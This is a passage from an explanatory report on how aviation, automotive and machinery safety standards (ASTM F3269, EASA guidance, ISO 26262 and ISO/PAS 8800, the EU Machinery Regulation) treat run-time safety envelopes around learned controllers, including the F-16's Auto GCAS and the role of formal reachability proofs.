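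The strictest separation rules concern data and control. Unchecked data must pass through an input manager, which checks that values are in range and consistent with each other, before it reaches the monitor or the recovery function. To enforce the no-bypass condition, the switch may accept commands only from the monitor. The practice recommends partitioning the software but does not require it, so it does not rule out a shared computer. Engineers must still detect and handle failures of the envelope's components.

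ASTM also allows several envelopes in one aircraft if they do not compete to control the same output. That condition does not guarantee safety. The envelopes on the two connected tanks met it, because one controlled a drain and the other an inlet valve, but the second tank still overflowed.

Easier updates are one of the practice's main attractions. ASTM says it allows the complex function to be upgraded after certification with minimal changes to the approval. The safety argument can stay the same, but some other evidence may have to change. ASTM recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and no frequent switching between controllers, and a retrained controller that flies closer to the limits could cause too many false alarms and too much switching.

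### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

ASTM's first example is a system that takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force has flown such a system, Auto GCAS, on its F-16s since 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is no longer heading for nearby terrain.

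The calculation finds the edge of a recoverable set. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft dives at 30° over flat ground at a constant 200 m/s, and the recovery can bend its path upwards with an acceleration of 40 m/s², about 4 g. The path follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 m, so the aircraft loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or 134 m, before it flies level. If it first takes one second to roll, it loses another 100 m, so the system has to act at a height of at least 234 m. In a 60° dive, the minimum is 673 m.

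A system that always acted at 673 m would protect the aircraft in both dives, but it would keep interrupting pilots who fly low on purpose. Calculating the height for each dive lets the system wait until a recovery is nearly the only option left.

By the early 2020s, the US Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. On one training flight over Arizona, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the resulting dive.

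The complex function in this example is the pilot. ASTM explains that even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated, and that a licence does not cover every way people fail. The record of rescues is therefore good evidence that an envelope can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because pilots rarely approach the ground by mistake, while a controller trained to fly low might reach the boundary on every flight. The number of rescues also does not give a failure rate, because that requires knowing how often the system should have acted but did not.

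F-16 pilots can override the system, for example if the terrain map is wrong. Letting a learned controller override it would violate the no-bypass condition.

### EASA's guidance and rules

EASA lets an envelope replace less of the evidence about the learned part. In its March 2024 concept paper, it asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model works on new inputs. EASA lists a monitor with a conventional backup as a way to reduce the remaining risk. The backup may compensate for gaps in learning assurance or in explanations of the model's behaviour, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security.

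EASA is more likely to want a backup when the learned component has a more critical role. The backup may have to meet independence requirements, which depend on the safety assessment. So an applicant could need both an envelope and substantial evidence about the network behind it.

Aviation standards assign components a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. In its paper, EASA says it will initially accept no learned components that contain items at level A or B. It also forbids lowering the level of an item inside the learned component.

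It is less clear whether an envelope outside the learned component can lower that component's level. EASA refers applicants to the usual aviation method, ARP4754B, which can allow one independent part to be at level A and another at level C when the hazard is catastrophic. A conventional envelope at level A might therefore bring a learned controller down to level C, a level at which EASA would consider it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer read the restriction more strictly, saying that EASA gives no credit merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. Even on the more generous reading, the learned controller would need the evidence for level C.

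Approval does not automatically carry over to an updated system. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, explain that a change to the development environment or the computer that runs the model requires an impact analysis to determine which objectives the applicant has to meet again. Retraining produces a new model, so the applicant needs new evidence of its performance even if the envelope stays the same. Wan and colleagues want to avoid this work because new versions of learned components appear too often for engineers to recertify the whole loop each time.

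The 2024 paper is guidance, and EASA's binding rules are still in preparation:

- In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, with reinforcement learning to follow. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.
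- In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" with no person present. Consultation closed on 12 August.
- In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still moving towards rules for specific uses.

The draft may offer another way to lower the assurance level. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that a system could drop one level if it makes flying safer overall, except where the most catastrophic failures are concerned. An envelope alone would not qualify a system for the reduction, but one like Auto GCAS would have a strong case if its pilot-saving function were learned.

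The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works project by project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network meets the rules. The network suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who decides whether to follow them, so Collins and the FAA could treat it as a level D function. Collins supplied a description of the network, its training data and test results. Although the network was only one part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason.

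### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics. It assigns safety requirements a level from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Components without such a requirement need only ordinary quality management. ISO 26262 is not a law, and a manufacturer that follows it still needs legal approval for its vehicles.

Assigning the safety function to an envelope can greatly reduce the requirements on the learned controller. Suppose a learned planner chooses a car's speed, and a rule-based envelope brakes whenever the car could otherwise hit something. If the envelope alone can meet the ASIL D requirement to avoid a collision, the planner may need only quality management for that hazard.

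The separation ISO 26262 requires between the planner and the envelope depends on how engineers assign the safety requirement. If only the envelope has the requirement, the standard requires freedom from interference, meaning a planner fault must not spread to the envelope. A planner that can overwrite the envelope's memory would violate this. If engineers instead split one requirement between two redundant parts, the parts must also have no common cause of failure, such as a shared power supply.

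If the envelope relies on a camera that it shares with the planner, the camera and the software that interprets its images have to meet the envelope's safety requirement, even if the planner has none. If that software is learned, the requirement applies to learned perception instead of the learned planner.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses AI in safety-related vehicle functions. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 and of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a network can work as its developers built it and still miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Manufacturers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, justify the data, and argue that the evidence is sufficient. An envelope can take over some of those requirements, but the manufacturer must still justify whatever remains with the learned part.

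After an update, ISO 26262 requires engineers to do an impact analysis and repeat the affected work. For a planner without safety requirements, they would check that the new version still respects the interface and cannot interfere with the envelope. An update to the envelope's learned perception would require new safety evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for monitoring after release, because traffic may change even if the software does not.

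### Machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The same applies to learned safety systems built into a machine.

This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep the safety function non-learned. Suppose a learned controller moves a robot arm, and a fixed program stops the arm whenever a person enters its area. The learned controller does not ensure the safety function, so this category does not apply to it. If a learned camera system detects the person, the category may well apply. The wording is less clear about a network that stops learning before it is sold, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

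Even behind an envelope, a self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while learning. An envelope that the controller cannot modify is a natural way to meet these requirements.

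The regulation requires that faults and logic errors in the control system not lead to hazardous situations, but it does not prescribe a particular separation between learned and fixed parts. Technical standards supply the details.

Under the regulation, an update is not a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer planned for it and it creates no new hazard. Retraining the robot's controller without changing the stop function could be such an update. If the safety function itself is learned and an outside body has approved the design, the manufacturer must report changes that may affect the design's conformity and get further approval.

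| | Evidence about the learned part | Separation from the envelope | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | largely replaced by the envelope | checked inputs; a switch that only the monitor controls | few changes to the approval |
| EASA's 2024 paper | still required; the envelope can cover some gaps | depends on the safety assessment | impact analysis and new evidence |
| ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | depends on the safety requirements it keeps | no interference; full independence for redundant parts | impact analysis |
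| EU Machinery Regulation | outside assessment if a self-evolving part ensures a safety function | no specific rule | depends on whether the change was planned and adds risk |

### Where a formal proof would enter

A reachability proof fits most obviously into ASTM's practice, which requires engineers to compute at design time the states from which each recovery function can assure safety. They also compute the states in which each monitor can detect trouble. The envelope covers only states in both kinds of set, and engineers may not use it elsewhere.

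The tank's fallback works from every level between 1 m and 9 m. If the sensor stops working above 8.5 m, the fallback covers levels only up to 8.5 m, and the upper threshold has to drop to 8.2 m. A reachability proof could establish the fallback's range, and a bisimulation could justify calculating it on the 163-state model. ASTM does not prescribe either method.

The coverage formula has a weakness when there are several recovery functions, because it counts a state as covered if at least one of them works there, even if the monitor would choose another. Under a separate requirement, the monitor must choose a suitable one, so a complete proof has to include that choice.

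In EASA's process, applicants show how conventional processing after the network changes the probability of failure, and a proof could support this step. EASA's suggested estimates start from the network's average error, which depends on the inputs it receives. A proof that holds for any controller could bound the risk after the envelope without using that average, but EASA would still expect learning assurance.

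Authorities have accepted formal proofs about conventional software. Airbus used them in place of some unit tests on the A380, and DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the airborne software standard, sets out how formal analysis can count as evidence. For neural networks, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods and run-time monitors as options EASA is still exploring. No authority appears to have publicly accepted a bisimulation or reachability proof as the basis for approving a learned controller behind an envelope.

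One practical obstacle is trust in the program that produces the proof. According to EASA's 2026 conference paper, AI-based tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The same reasoning favours provers whose results a small, separate program can check. A reachability tool that reports only "safe" gives an assessor much less to examine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists another open problem in combining proofs, test results and operating records into one certification case and keeping it valid as the system changes.
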